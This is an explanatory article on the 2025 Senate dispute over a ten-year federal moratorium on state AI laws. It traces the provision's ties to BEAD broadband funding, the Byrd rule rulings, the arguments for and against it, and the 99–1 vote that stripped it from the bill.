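# The Senate Fight over the AI Moratorium and the 99–1 Vote to Remove It

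## How the moratorium reached the Senate and what Cruz's broadband condition did

President Trump's tax and spending bill included a provision meant to stop states from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Senate then narrowly passed the bill, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

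The moratorium came from the House, in Section 43201 of its bill. For ten years from enactment, it would have barred states, counties and cities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress often pairs preemption with a national rule on the same subject, but Section 43201 contained no such rule for AI. The full text is in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

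The exceptions were narrow. A state law was exempt if its primary purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, if it imposed no substantive requirement on AI beyond those in federal law or a generally applicable law (one that covers AI along with other things), and if any fee it charged was reasonable and equal for comparable systems. The drafters joined these tests with "and", so read literally, a law had to pass all three. Provisions carrying criminal penalties had a separate exemption, which House Republicans added shortly before the vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

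### Why a plain ban was in trouble

Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so they used budget reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. The Byrd rule bars from such a bill any provision that has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the ban, explains the procedure in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). Any senator may object to a provision. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official (Elizabeth MacDonough in 2025), and overturning a ruling against the provision takes 60 votes.

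A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. Section 43201 included $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems, but that money did not depend on what the states did.

The way around this was to make the ban a condition of a federal grant. A policy can survive the Byrd rule if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, according to *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization. If the federal government pays a state to deploy AI and asks in return that the state not obstruct AI, that request is arguably a term of the spending. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, took this route on June 5. A committee aide told reporters that the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped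 Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*.

### The June 5 text

Cruz attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. Stephanie Weiner (2025), NTIA's former chief counsel, reports in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* that all 56 eligible states and territories had joined, and that by the end of 2024 NTIA had obligated all the money, meaning that it had legally committed it to them. Allocations ranged from $27 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas. But the states could not draw on most of the money until NTIA gave further approvals, and in June 2025 the agency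 changed the rules and required them to rework their plans. Much of the later argument was about this money that had been committed to the states but that they could not yet spend.

The new draft added $500 million to BEAD and made AI infrastructure an eligible use of the program's funds. Most reporters understood the moratorium in this draft as a funding condition that a state could avoid by declining the money. Roll Call (2025) ran the headline "AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package."

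The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disagreed. In *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, it cited the operative sentence, subsection (q), under which "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof may enforce" a law regulating AI for ten years. Every state is an eligible entity under BEAD, whether or not it accepts more funding. Subsection (p) withheld new BEAD funds from a state that broke the moratorium, and subsection (g) let the government take back earlier funds. On the Center's reading, these were penalties for violating a ban that already applied to every state.

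The House text supports the Center's reading of the draft. Cruz's sentence is the same as the House sentence, except that it replaces "State" with "eligible entity". The Center acknowledged that a court might read it more narrowly, and the heading of subsection (p), which refers to funds "conditioned on compliance with moratorium", shows how reporters came to the other view. Cruz added the missing words in his next draft.

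### The "temporary pause" and its clauses

Over the weekend of June 21–22, MacDonough cleared a rewritten version, now called a "temporary pause", and Cruz published it on June 25. Her decision went against the view of the Center for American Progress that even a true funding condition would probably fail, because its real aim was to change state policy and the spending was only a means to that end. Sources told Axios (2025) that a new $25 million set-aside had helped, and Democratic committee staff said the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) now estimated that parts of the section would have a small budgetary effect.

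The June 25 mechanism had these parts.

The new BEAD funding totaled $500 million. NTIA had to spend $25 million of it negotiating master services agreements, standing contracts that fix prices and terms in advance, so that states could buy AI infrastructure at a discount. Subsection (r) required a state to use those agreements or show that its own contracts were at least as cost-effective. The Center for American Progress treated this requirement as trivial.

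Subsection (p), the funding condition, barred NTIA from obligating BEAD money "for expenditures of" a state "or any other subgrantee" that was out of compliance. A subgrantee is the company or local body that the state pays to build the network.

Subsection (q), the pause itself, now bound only a state to which NTIA obligated BEAD amounts after the bill became law. For ten years such a state could not enforce its AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, justified the length by the period for spending the new money, and the condition by the need to keep a state from taking federal AI funds while "hindering AI deployment". That is the Byrd rule argument in plain clothes. (Supporters' wider motive was to avoid a patchwork of state rules.)

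Subsection (g) provided the enforcement power. BEAD's law already let NTIA deobligate a grant (withdraw the commitment) for reasons such as wasteful spending or poor performance. Cruz added failure to comply with (q) or (r) as another reason.

Subsection (j) required states to certify in their regular BEAD reports that they were complying.

How much a state gave up depended on the definitions, the broadest of which was "automated decision system". It covered any computer process based on AI, machine learning, data analysis or statistical models if the process produced a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, that materially influenced or replaced a human decision. A process could meet this definition without using AI. The office of Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought it could cover the formulas used for insurance decisions and utility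 rates.

### $500 million or $42.45 billion

Cruz maintained that a state accepted the pause "if and only if" it chose to take a share of the new $500 million. When a reporter asked whether states that refused would keep their broadband grants, his office replied that NTIA had already obligated all the old money and that CBO had confirmed the condition covered only the new money (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). The argument has some force because subsections (p) and (q) applied to obligations made after enactment, and NTIA had made the old ones the year before.

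Cantwell answered in a clause-by-clause memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. She argued that NTIA had obligated money to the states, but no state had yet obligated any to its subgrantees. Because (p) mentioned subgrantees, she said, a state would have to comply with the pause before it could pay a broadband company after enactment. She added that the certification rule applied to every state in BEAD, including those that wanted none of the new money. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, helped her case on the day the text came out by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which an optional grant that some states would refuse could hardly do.

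Cantwell's reading of (p) works only if "obligated" covers payments by a state as well as commitments by NTIA, and it is unclear whether a court would accept that. The Institute for Law & AI reached a similar result without relying on that definition. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Bullock and Arnold agreed with Cruz that (p) and (q) depended on new obligations. They disagreed with him about (g), which let the department withdraw "grant funds" from a state out of compliance and did not limit those funds by date or appropriation. On their reading, a state that took a small share of the new money and later violated the pause, even by accident, could lose its whole broadband grant.

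They also thought the pause could reach states that took none of the new money. NTIA could withdraw a state's old money for poor performance, and offering that money again would create a new obligation with the pause attached. Weiner thought this would be hard to challenge in court because NTIA's BEAD decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. She also argued that if Cruz had wanted to reach only the $500 million, he could have cross-referenced the paragraph that appropriated it.

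The critics therefore had the stronger argument about the June 25 text, chiefly because of (g). MacDonough evidently had doubts too. On June 26 Bloomberg reported that she had told Cruz the pause might break the rules after all and had advised him to rewrite it, according to an update that the Center for American Progress added to its next article, *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The next day Senate Democrats announced her conclusion that the provision complied with the Byrd rule as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, as Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*.

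### What the June 27 text fixed

The Center said the version released on June 27 resolved nearly all of its objections about the older funding. That version added the cross-reference Weiner had asked for. The cross-reference's wording appears in the five-year compromise that followed within days, which Senator Marsha Blackburn's office posted in full. The table traces each clause from the first Senate draft to the wording in the compromise.

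| Clause | June 5 | June 25 | Narrowed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p) funding condition | Blocks any new BEAD obligation to a state out of compliance | Same, with "expenditures" and subgrantees added | Blocks only the new $500 million |
| (q) pause | Binds every state | Binds states that receive any BEAD obligation after enactment | Binds only states that receive new money |
| (g) deobligation | Any state out of compliance can lose its BEAD grant | Same | Only states that receive new money can lose their BEAD grant |
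| (j) certification | Every state | Every state | Only states that receive new money |

A state that declined the new fund no longer had to certify anything. If NTIA withdrew the state's old grant and offered it again, the pause was no longer a condition of the grant.

The objection in the third row survived. Subsection (g) now applied only to a state that had taken new money, but such a state could still lose "grant funds awarded", without limit. Cruz's office did not really contest this. *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) gives the office's position on June 30, which was that states could have BEAD funding rescinded only if they took the extra money. That is hard to reconcile with MacDonough's requirement that the conditions reach only the new $500 million, and Arnold and Bullock thought the text still had the problem that afternoon.

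Utah, for example, was allocated $317 million in BEAD funds according to Cantwell's memo, about 0.75 percent of the program. The bill set no separate formula for the new $500 million, but if NTIA had divided it in the same proportions as the old money, Utah's share would have been about $3.7 million, or $3.5 million after the $25 million set-aside. Utah also had laws that the pause would have covered, including a requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. Keeping those laws would have cost Utah $3.7 million if Cruz was right about his June 25 text, and could have cost it $317 million if his critics were right. Under the narrowed wording, Utah could have kept both its laws and its existing broadband grant by declining the new money, but accepting the $3.7 million and then enforcing a forbidden law would have put the $317 million at risk. On the same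 assumption about how NTIA would divide the money, every state's existing allocation, including that of Blackburn's Tennessee, was about 85 times its share of the new funds.

Given those odds, a state that valued its AI laws had good reason to refuse. The change that satisfied the parliamentarian therefore also made the pause much less able to produce the single national standard Lutnick had promised, unless the department could find a way to make states accept it.

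Cantwell's remaining argument, on June 30, was that Lutnick could fold the $500 million into the formula that divides BEAD money and then refuse to approve any broadband plan that left it out. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong". The narrowed wording did not require any state to take the money, so her concern depended on how the Commerce Department might use its power to approve plans. That concern was plausible. Weiner notes that NTIA can and does attach new conditions when it approves a state's plan, and the agency had just rewritten the rules midway through the program.

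### Could companies have sued?

Bullock and Arnold thought both sides of the funding dispute were probably also wrong to assume that the Commerce Department would decide how strictly to enforce the pause. Subsection (q) flatly barred a state that met its criteria from enforcing its AI laws. It did not mention the department or leave anything to the Secretary's discretion, and neither the amendment nor the BEAD statute made loss of funds the only remedy. Congress had used similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from regulating airline prices, and courts had let private parties sue under that act to block state enforcement. Bullock and Arnold cited the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* as an example.

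An AI company that expected a state to sue could have cited the pause and asked a federal court to declare that the state could not enforce its law. If the state had already sued, the company could have raised the pause as a defense and asked the judge to dismiss the case. Because companies could take these steps themselves, a state that had taken the money could not have relied on a lenient Secretary of Commerce. The amendment also had no clause letting a state return the money and resume enforcement.

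This raised a second Byrd rule problem, separate from the one about the $42.45 billion. Arnold and Bullock argued that a promise not to enforce AI laws can be a term of a grant, because the state makes it to the government that is paying. But lawsuits by companies come long after the state has taken the money, involve parties with no role in the grant, and can defeat a state's law without changing federal spending. A right to bring such lawsuits is therefore hard to describe as a necessary condition of an outlay. As far as the two lawyers could tell, MacDonough had not ruled on the question. They proposed adding a sentence that would make denial or withdrawal of the new BEAD money the only means of enforcement, which the five-year text did not have.

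## The case for pausing state AI laws

Cruz's staff named the pause's backers in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, published when MacDonough cleared the narrowed text. Many were business associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the Consumer Technology Association. Club for Growth, Americans for Prosperity and Americans for Tax Reform, which campaign for low taxes and limited government, also backed it. In the administration, Lutnick and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that made it their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

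Some supporters of the pause spent heavily. The American Edge Project, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on cable and digital advertising, according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, worked through Senate offices and used targeted emails, calls and texts.

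### The "learning period"

The idea appears to go back to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon partly fund. He proposed it in May 2024 in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He argued that a pause on new AI rules would give developers, especially small ones, "breathing space". It would also give lawmakers time to test their predictions about which problems needed regulation before writing them into law.

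Section 43201, the pause Congress took up, restrained only the states. Thierer's pause would also have bound the federal government, by blocking any new general-purpose AI regulator or licensing scheme. It was narrower in that it would have left education, insurance and law enforcement to the states, fields that Section 43201 did not reserve for them.

Thierer (2024) presented the proposal to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that June. The following April, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) gave a House Energy and Commerce working group a more tactical reason for it. He would have preferred Congress to override state AI laws permanently, but he doubted members could agree on what a federal framework should contain, and a moratorium offered "a way out of this predicament". The full committee approved Section 43201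 six weeks later.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in a piece for the institute that a pause would also push Congress to act. As long as states were passing laws, he said, federal lawmakers could point to them and avoid making hard decisions themselves. This is a guess about incentives, and a pause could easily have had the opposite effect, since companies content with no new rules would have had ten years to resist federal ones.

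### Fifty rulebooks, or one from Sacramento

A developer usually sells the same model in every state. Supporters therefore argued that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, and that fifty sets of rules would burden it. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in May that it was hard to work out "how to comply with 50 different sets of regulations". Thierer pointed out that state bills used terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" inconsistently, and that many defined artificial intelligence differently. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, cited 57 definitions of AI in state legislation.

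Supporters often went further and called the state laws "conflicting". When Obsolete asked for examples of AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time, Chilson gave none. Colorado's requirement that companies keep hiring data to prove they did not discriminate seems to conflict with Californians' right to have their data deleted, but California exempts data that another law requires a company to keep. Companies typically follow the strictest rule that applies to them.

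That answer weakens the claim of conflict but strengthens another of the supporters' arguments. If companies build to the strictest rule, a state with a market too large to abandon can legislate for everyone else. Thierer called this the "Sacramento Effect", after the "Brussels Effect" by which European Union rules spread abroad. The Senate Commerce Committee argued on grounds of democratic fairness that every American deserved a say in how AI develops, so no one state should write the rules for all of them.

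Cruz's main example was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required the largest AI developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. He compared it to a "California DMV for AI model registration" and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The actual events support Cruz's case better than his account does, because a bill that would have bound developers far outside California needed only the governor's signature to become law.

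The argument works best for laws of this kind, which govern how a company builds a model it sells everywhere. It does little to justify suspending Utah's disclosure rule, which the pause also covered, because a company can follow that rule in Utah without changing what it does in Ohio.

### Bills and laws

Supporters relied on large numbers to show that the patchwork was real. The figures in circulation measured different things.

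| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 743 | AI bills introduced in the United States in all of 2024 | Thierer |
| More than 900 | AI-related bills introduced from January to March 2025 | Thierer |
| More than 1,000 | AI-related bills introduced from January to May 2025, most of them in the states | Frazier and Thierer |
| Nearly 100 | State AI laws in force | Reason |
| More than 200 | State laws that the pause would probably have blocked | Public Citizen, a consumer group, cited by Obsolete |

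The third figure comes from Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, and the fourth from Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The first three figures count bills introduced, including those that died in committee. "AI-related" is also a loose label that can include bills that placed no duty on companies. Public Citizen's total is probably higher than Reason's because Public Citizen counted the laws the provision would affect, and the definition of "automated decision system" was broad enough to cover laws that few people would consider AI laws.

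Supporters of a pause sometimes counted bills as laws. At the end of June, Thierer spoke of a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws". Reason quoted him in an article that gave its own count of nearly 100.

Supporters of the moratorium cited Colorado's May 2024 law more than any other enacted law. It aims to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for consequential decisions. Thierer objected that it imposed paperwork in advance on the assumption that AI systems are biased. Even Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed it, warned at the time of "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" and asked Congress to preempt varied state rules. Frazier and Thierer counted him among the moratorium's proponents.

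They also named two bills, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and an Illinois bill on AI safety protocols, which together would have required developers to file reports and undergo regular outside audits. But in June 2025 none of these measures had yet imposed compliance costs. Colorado's law had not taken effect, New York's governor had not acted on the RAISE Act, and the Illinois bill was still pending. The supporters' evidence of harm was therefore mostly a forecast, though they had good evidence that states wanted to regulate AI, including Republican Texas, whose governor had just signed a broad AI law.

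### Who would bear the cost

Cruz presented the pause as protection for small companies. In a May post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, he warned that "Big Tech giants" would "corner the market" if regulation drove small companies out. This reasoning is sound within limits, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. For example, a lawyer needs about as long to explain a statute to a company of ten people as to one of ten thousand. The American Innovators Network said that obeying a patchwork of state laws "on a paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry for start-ups.

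The supporters' examples fit this argument poorly. SB 1047 mainly targeted the largest developers, and the RAISE Act targeted developers of powerful models. Colorado's law is a better example because it also covers businesses that merely use AI. Even so, a state could exempt small firms, which would be a much smaller step than suspending the law for everyone. Microsoft and Meta also wanted the pause, so it is hard to see the pause chiefly as a defense against them.

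### The race with China

Cruz said on CNBC on June 5 that a patchwork of state laws would drive AI development abroad and "cause America to lose the AI race to China". After the vote, he said the race mattered because the winner's values would shape the technology, and a Chinese victory would make AI "a tool for global surveillance and control", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*.

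Industry executives had given Cruz some support at a hearing on May 8, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Altman said American models were the best in the world, but not by "a huge amount of time". When Cruz asked what would happen if America adopted a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, warned against preapproval requirements "including at state levels", and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, said a patchwork of rules would cause friction.

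Cruz's question was about needing permission before releasing a product, but the pause covered far more than that. At the same hearing, Altman told another senator that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". When a third senator asked what they most needed from government, the executives talked about electricians, supply chains and permission to build. Smith said Microsoft's biggest permitting problem in the United States was a federal wetlands permit, which often took 18 to 24 months, compared with six to nine months for state and local permits. State AI laws were only a small part of what the witnesses said was slowing them down.

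China also regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Obsolete noted that Chinese chatbots switched off image recognition during the national college entrance exams that June, and that Chinese developers had still reportedly cut the American lead from years to months. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation by itself would lose the United States the AI race, but a weaker one to Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, who objected to "a fractured, state-by-state system", because China's main AI rules are national.

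### The internet tax precedent

Cruz opened the May hearing by saying that Washington had regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s, and that a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, passed in 1998, had kept the states from splintering online commerce. By 2000, he said, the country had seen five straight years of historic highs in productivity gains, while Europe had regulated heavily and fallen behind.

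The internet tax moratorium began with a three-year term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). It stopped states from placing new taxes on internet access. It also banned multiple or discriminatory taxes on online sales, so a state could tax a book bought online, but not at a higher rate than the same book in a shop. This second rule is a fair model for Cruz's provision, which would also have let states apply general laws to AI while stopping them from singling it out.

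In other respects the 1998 act was much gentler. It let thirteen states that already taxed internet access continue to do so, whereas the AI pause would have suspended existing laws. The act also set up a commission to study electronic commerce, while neither the House nor Cruz assigned anyone to study AI during the proposed learning period. Finally, the act took away only revenue, which states could raise in other ways, but they would have no such substitute for safety rules they could not enforce.

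Congress extended the act eight times and made it permanent in 2016, which suggests that members thought it had worked, but also that a temporary limit on the states may not stay temporary. The moratorium began in October 1998, so a boom that had brought five years of gains by 2000 must have started well before it. Cruz credited both technology and shale oil and gas for America's lead over Europe.

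Thierer offered a second precedent, a 2004 law that limits regulation of commercial human spaceflight. It is closer to the AI moratorium than the first because it limits regulation rather than taxes, but it restrains federal regulators rather than states. Frazier and Thierer also cited the laws that bar states from regulating airline prices and trucking. Federal agencies still oversee safety in both industries.

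### The law that would remain

Supporters argued that existing laws would still apply to AI during the pause. Frazier and Thierer wrote that states would still have civil rights law, product defect law, product recall powers, common law lawsuits and bans on unfair and deceptive practices. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden: "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." Someone who cloned a voice to steal money would still be committing fraud, and a lender whose software discriminated by race would still be breaking civil rights law. Cruz's committee said that technology-neutral laws on privacy and children's online safety would also stay in force.

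This argument reflected Thierer's view that governments should judge AI systems by their results rather than their design. General laws mostly work that way, applying after someone has suffered harm, noticed it and complained. Colorado's law and the New York bill would instead make companies look for the harm first. The supporters' reply will convince people who trust courts and regulators to deal with harm afterwards, but it offers less to someone who doesn't know about the harm, such as a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her.

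The boundary between AI laws and general laws was also harder to draw than supporters suggested. Frazier and Thierer advised states to strengthen their general rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending" instead of writing a law on AI discrimination in lending. But the pause covered automated decision systems by name, and it exempted a general law only if the law treated comparable systems outside the covered categories the same way. A law limited to automated lending would probably not have qualified.

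### Where supporters differed

Not all the technology companies had asked for this pause. Obsolete compared what they told the Trump administration when it invited comments on its AI plans early in 2025. OpenAI wanted to replace state laws with a voluntary national framework. Google also wanted a national framework for the most advanced models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked Congress to preempt state restrictions on developing models. The proposal from TechNet, a trade group, was closest to the eventual provision, but its moratorium would have covered only laws on developing the most advanced models and lasted only until national standards existed. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption.

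A technology lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that it came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbyist said larger companies all wanted a blanket ban but had worried it would look greedy. By June, Microsoft was lobbying for the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it.

Supporters described the scope of the pause differently. *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, from the start-up lobby American Innovators Network, defended a pause on "new or pending" state laws in response to members of Congress who feared it would be retroactive. The National Retail Federation endorsed a moratorium on "both future and existing" laws, which matched the text of the provision.

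Trump's position before the final weekend is hard to establish. In a January order, he called for American dominance in AI but did not ask Congress to override state laws. Cruz's staff quoted Vice President JD Vance's speech against overregulation in their fact sheet, but Vance expected the provision to drop out of the bill. The clearest report of Trump's view came from Cruz. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Cruz told the Senate that the president had called the deal with Blackburn "a terrific agreement". That deal, for a five-year pause, did not exist until the last weekend of June.

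## Why governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups and populist Republicans opposed it

A Senate amendment fails on a tie, so Cruz could keep the pause in the bill with every Democrat against him if he lost no more than three Republican senators. Much of the pressure on those senators came from other Republicans, in state government and in Trump's movement, who had little in common with the civil rights and consumer groups that also opposed the pause. Opponents also wrote about different versions of the pause, from the flat ban in the House bill to the five-year compromise, and an objection to one version does not always apply to another.

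### State officials

Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in mid-May, before the House voted on its flat ban. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they called it "irresponsible" to stop all state action while Congress failed to act. They had a professional stake because much of their job is enforcing state law. Blackburn, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, later put the number of state attorneys general at 37, perhaps because she left out signers from the territories.

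Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, conceded more to the other side. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, he accepted that states acting alone risked creating a "patchwork quilt" and quoted a warning that cited Colorado's own law as an example. He still thought a broad moratorium without a federal framework would make matters worse.

On June 3, 260 state lawmakers sent both chambers of Congress a letter opposing the House-passed text. The signers came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, a release from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbied against the moratorium. Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative in South Carolina, and Liz Larson, who leads the Democrats in South Dakota's Senate, headed the list. The lawmakers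 said they had already passed laws on consumer transparency, government purchases of technology, health care and artists' rights, according to extracts in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws Regulations* (2025). They wrote that the ban would undo those laws and leave them unable to respond to new problems.

The bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures announced its letter on June 24. The Senate version was public by then, so the group's executive committee objected to tying the moratorium to broadband money as well as to its ten-year length. NCSL (2025) asked Congress to work with the states "without coercion or federal overreach". On June 26, NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published a joint letter against the moratorium on behalf of states, cities and counties.

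The letter that mattered most to Republican senators came on June 27 from 17 Republican governors, including Sarah Sanders of Arkansas, Brian Kemp of Georgia and Bill Lee of Tennessee. They praised the rest of the bill and "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance", but would not accept suspending their laws while waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress" (Republican governors, 2025). They cited Arkansas's rules on AI copyright, on using a person's likeness without consent and on sexually explicit AI images, along with Utah's disclosure law. Greg Abbott of Texas, who had just signed a broad AI law, did not join them.

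The governors addressed the ten-year text, describing it as a prohibition and never mentioning broadband. That description fits the House bill better than the Senate's, which by then let states keep their AI laws if they turned down the new broadband money.

All these letters relied on an argument about federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. Part of the argument was about rights. Protecting residents is a state's job, and Congress should not take it away in a budget bill without debate. The other part was practical. The governors called states "laboratories of democracy", meaning that if states try different rules, everyone can see which ones work. Thierer had wanted lawmakers to wait and learn before they regulated, whereas the governors expected to learn by trying out rules. The governors' approach suits a law like Utah's better than one like SB 1047, because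 SB 1047 would have involved every other state in the experiment.

### Child-safety groups, consumer groups and artists

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents on media and technology, helped organize letters against successive versions of the moratorium. On May 21, it and three partners led 77 groups in opposing the House committee's text (Common Sense Media, 2025). By June 28, the coalition against the ten-year moratorium had grown to more than 140 organizations, according to Encode AI (2025), one of those partners. On June 30, more than 130 organizations also rejected the five-year compromise. Those signers ranged politically from the NAACP to the Center for Arizona Policy, a conservative Christian group.

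The opponents' clearest example was chatbots. Utah bars mental health chatbots from soliciting users with advertisements, and several states require "AI companions", chatbots that act as a friend or partner, to disclose that they are not human. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) listed both kinds of law as at risk. Both impose duties specifically on AI, which the moratorium would have forbidden.

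The threat to social media laws is harder to judge. An algorithm chooses what appears in TikTok's For You feed, so the feed could count as an automated decision system. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Cochrane (2025) warned in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* that the ban could therefore reach laws in at least 12 states that require age checks or parental consent for minors. But a rule about who may open an account does not regulate how the feed works, and Cruz's committee maintained that technology-neutral child-safety laws would survive. A law against algorithmic feeds for children would have been much harder to defend against the moratorium.

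Opponents sometimes overstated the moratorium's effect on laws against sexual deepfakes, which are realistic AI images of real people. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told The Texas Tribune that her state could no longer enforce its protections against AI child pornography. But the House bill exempted provisions with criminal penalties, so prosecutors could have kept using criminal bans under that version. Cruz had also just steered a federal law through Congress that makes it a crime to share real or AI-generated nude images without consent and requires platforms to remove them. The moratorium was a greater threat to state civil laws, such as those that let victims sue.

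Civil rights and consumer groups worried about AI decisions hidden from the people they affect. In a June 30 letter, the ACLU (2025) said the moratorium would weaken state protections against AI discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment. It urged senators to support an amendment by Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts that would remove the whole provision, and said it would score the vote. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected to the five-year version because it could override state rules on self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

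Musicians' groups, including the Music Artists Coalition and the Society of Composers & Lyricists, signed the June 30 coalition letter chiefly to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against AI imitation of performers' voices and likenesses. The American Federation of Teachers also signed the letter.

### Populists and social conservatives

Ron Johnson of Wisconsin objected because he was "not a real fan of the federal government" and did not want it to set any AI standard for now. "Let the states experiment," he said in a news report reposted as Spiegelstuff's *Technology GOP squares off over AI ban* (2025). Josh Hawley of Missouri was more concerned about companies taking people's personal information and artists' songs and writing, and he asked NOTUS whether people had no right to protect such things. Rand Paul of Kentucky said he would support an amendment to remove the provision.

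In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. On June 3 she said so on X, called the provision a violation of states' rights and promised to vote no if it was still there when the bill came back from the Senate, NOTUS reported. She repeated this at a hearing two days later. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so her switch would have defeated it if nobody else changed sides. Speaker Mike Johnson still backed the provision, which he considered vital for national security, according to Caldwell (2025), in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Thierer doubted that Republicans would carry out such threats, because many feared a primary challenge if they crossed Trump. Members of the House Freedom Caucus, a hard-line conservative group, also wrote in June asking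 for the provision to be removed, Axios (2025) reported.

Heritage's analysts shared Cruz's dislike of California's AI rules but argued that his plan would not stop them. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, compared California's $1.9 billion broadband award with its annual budget of about $327 billion, and New York's $664.6 million award with its budget of about $254 billion. Both states could afford to refuse the money and keep regulating, while small rural states could not. They wrote that the result might be "rule-by-Sacramento and Albany", with conservative states no longer able to offer an alternative. They wrote this on June 26, when states seemed to risk losing their whole award. The next day's text eased the pressure on rural states but still left California free to regulate.

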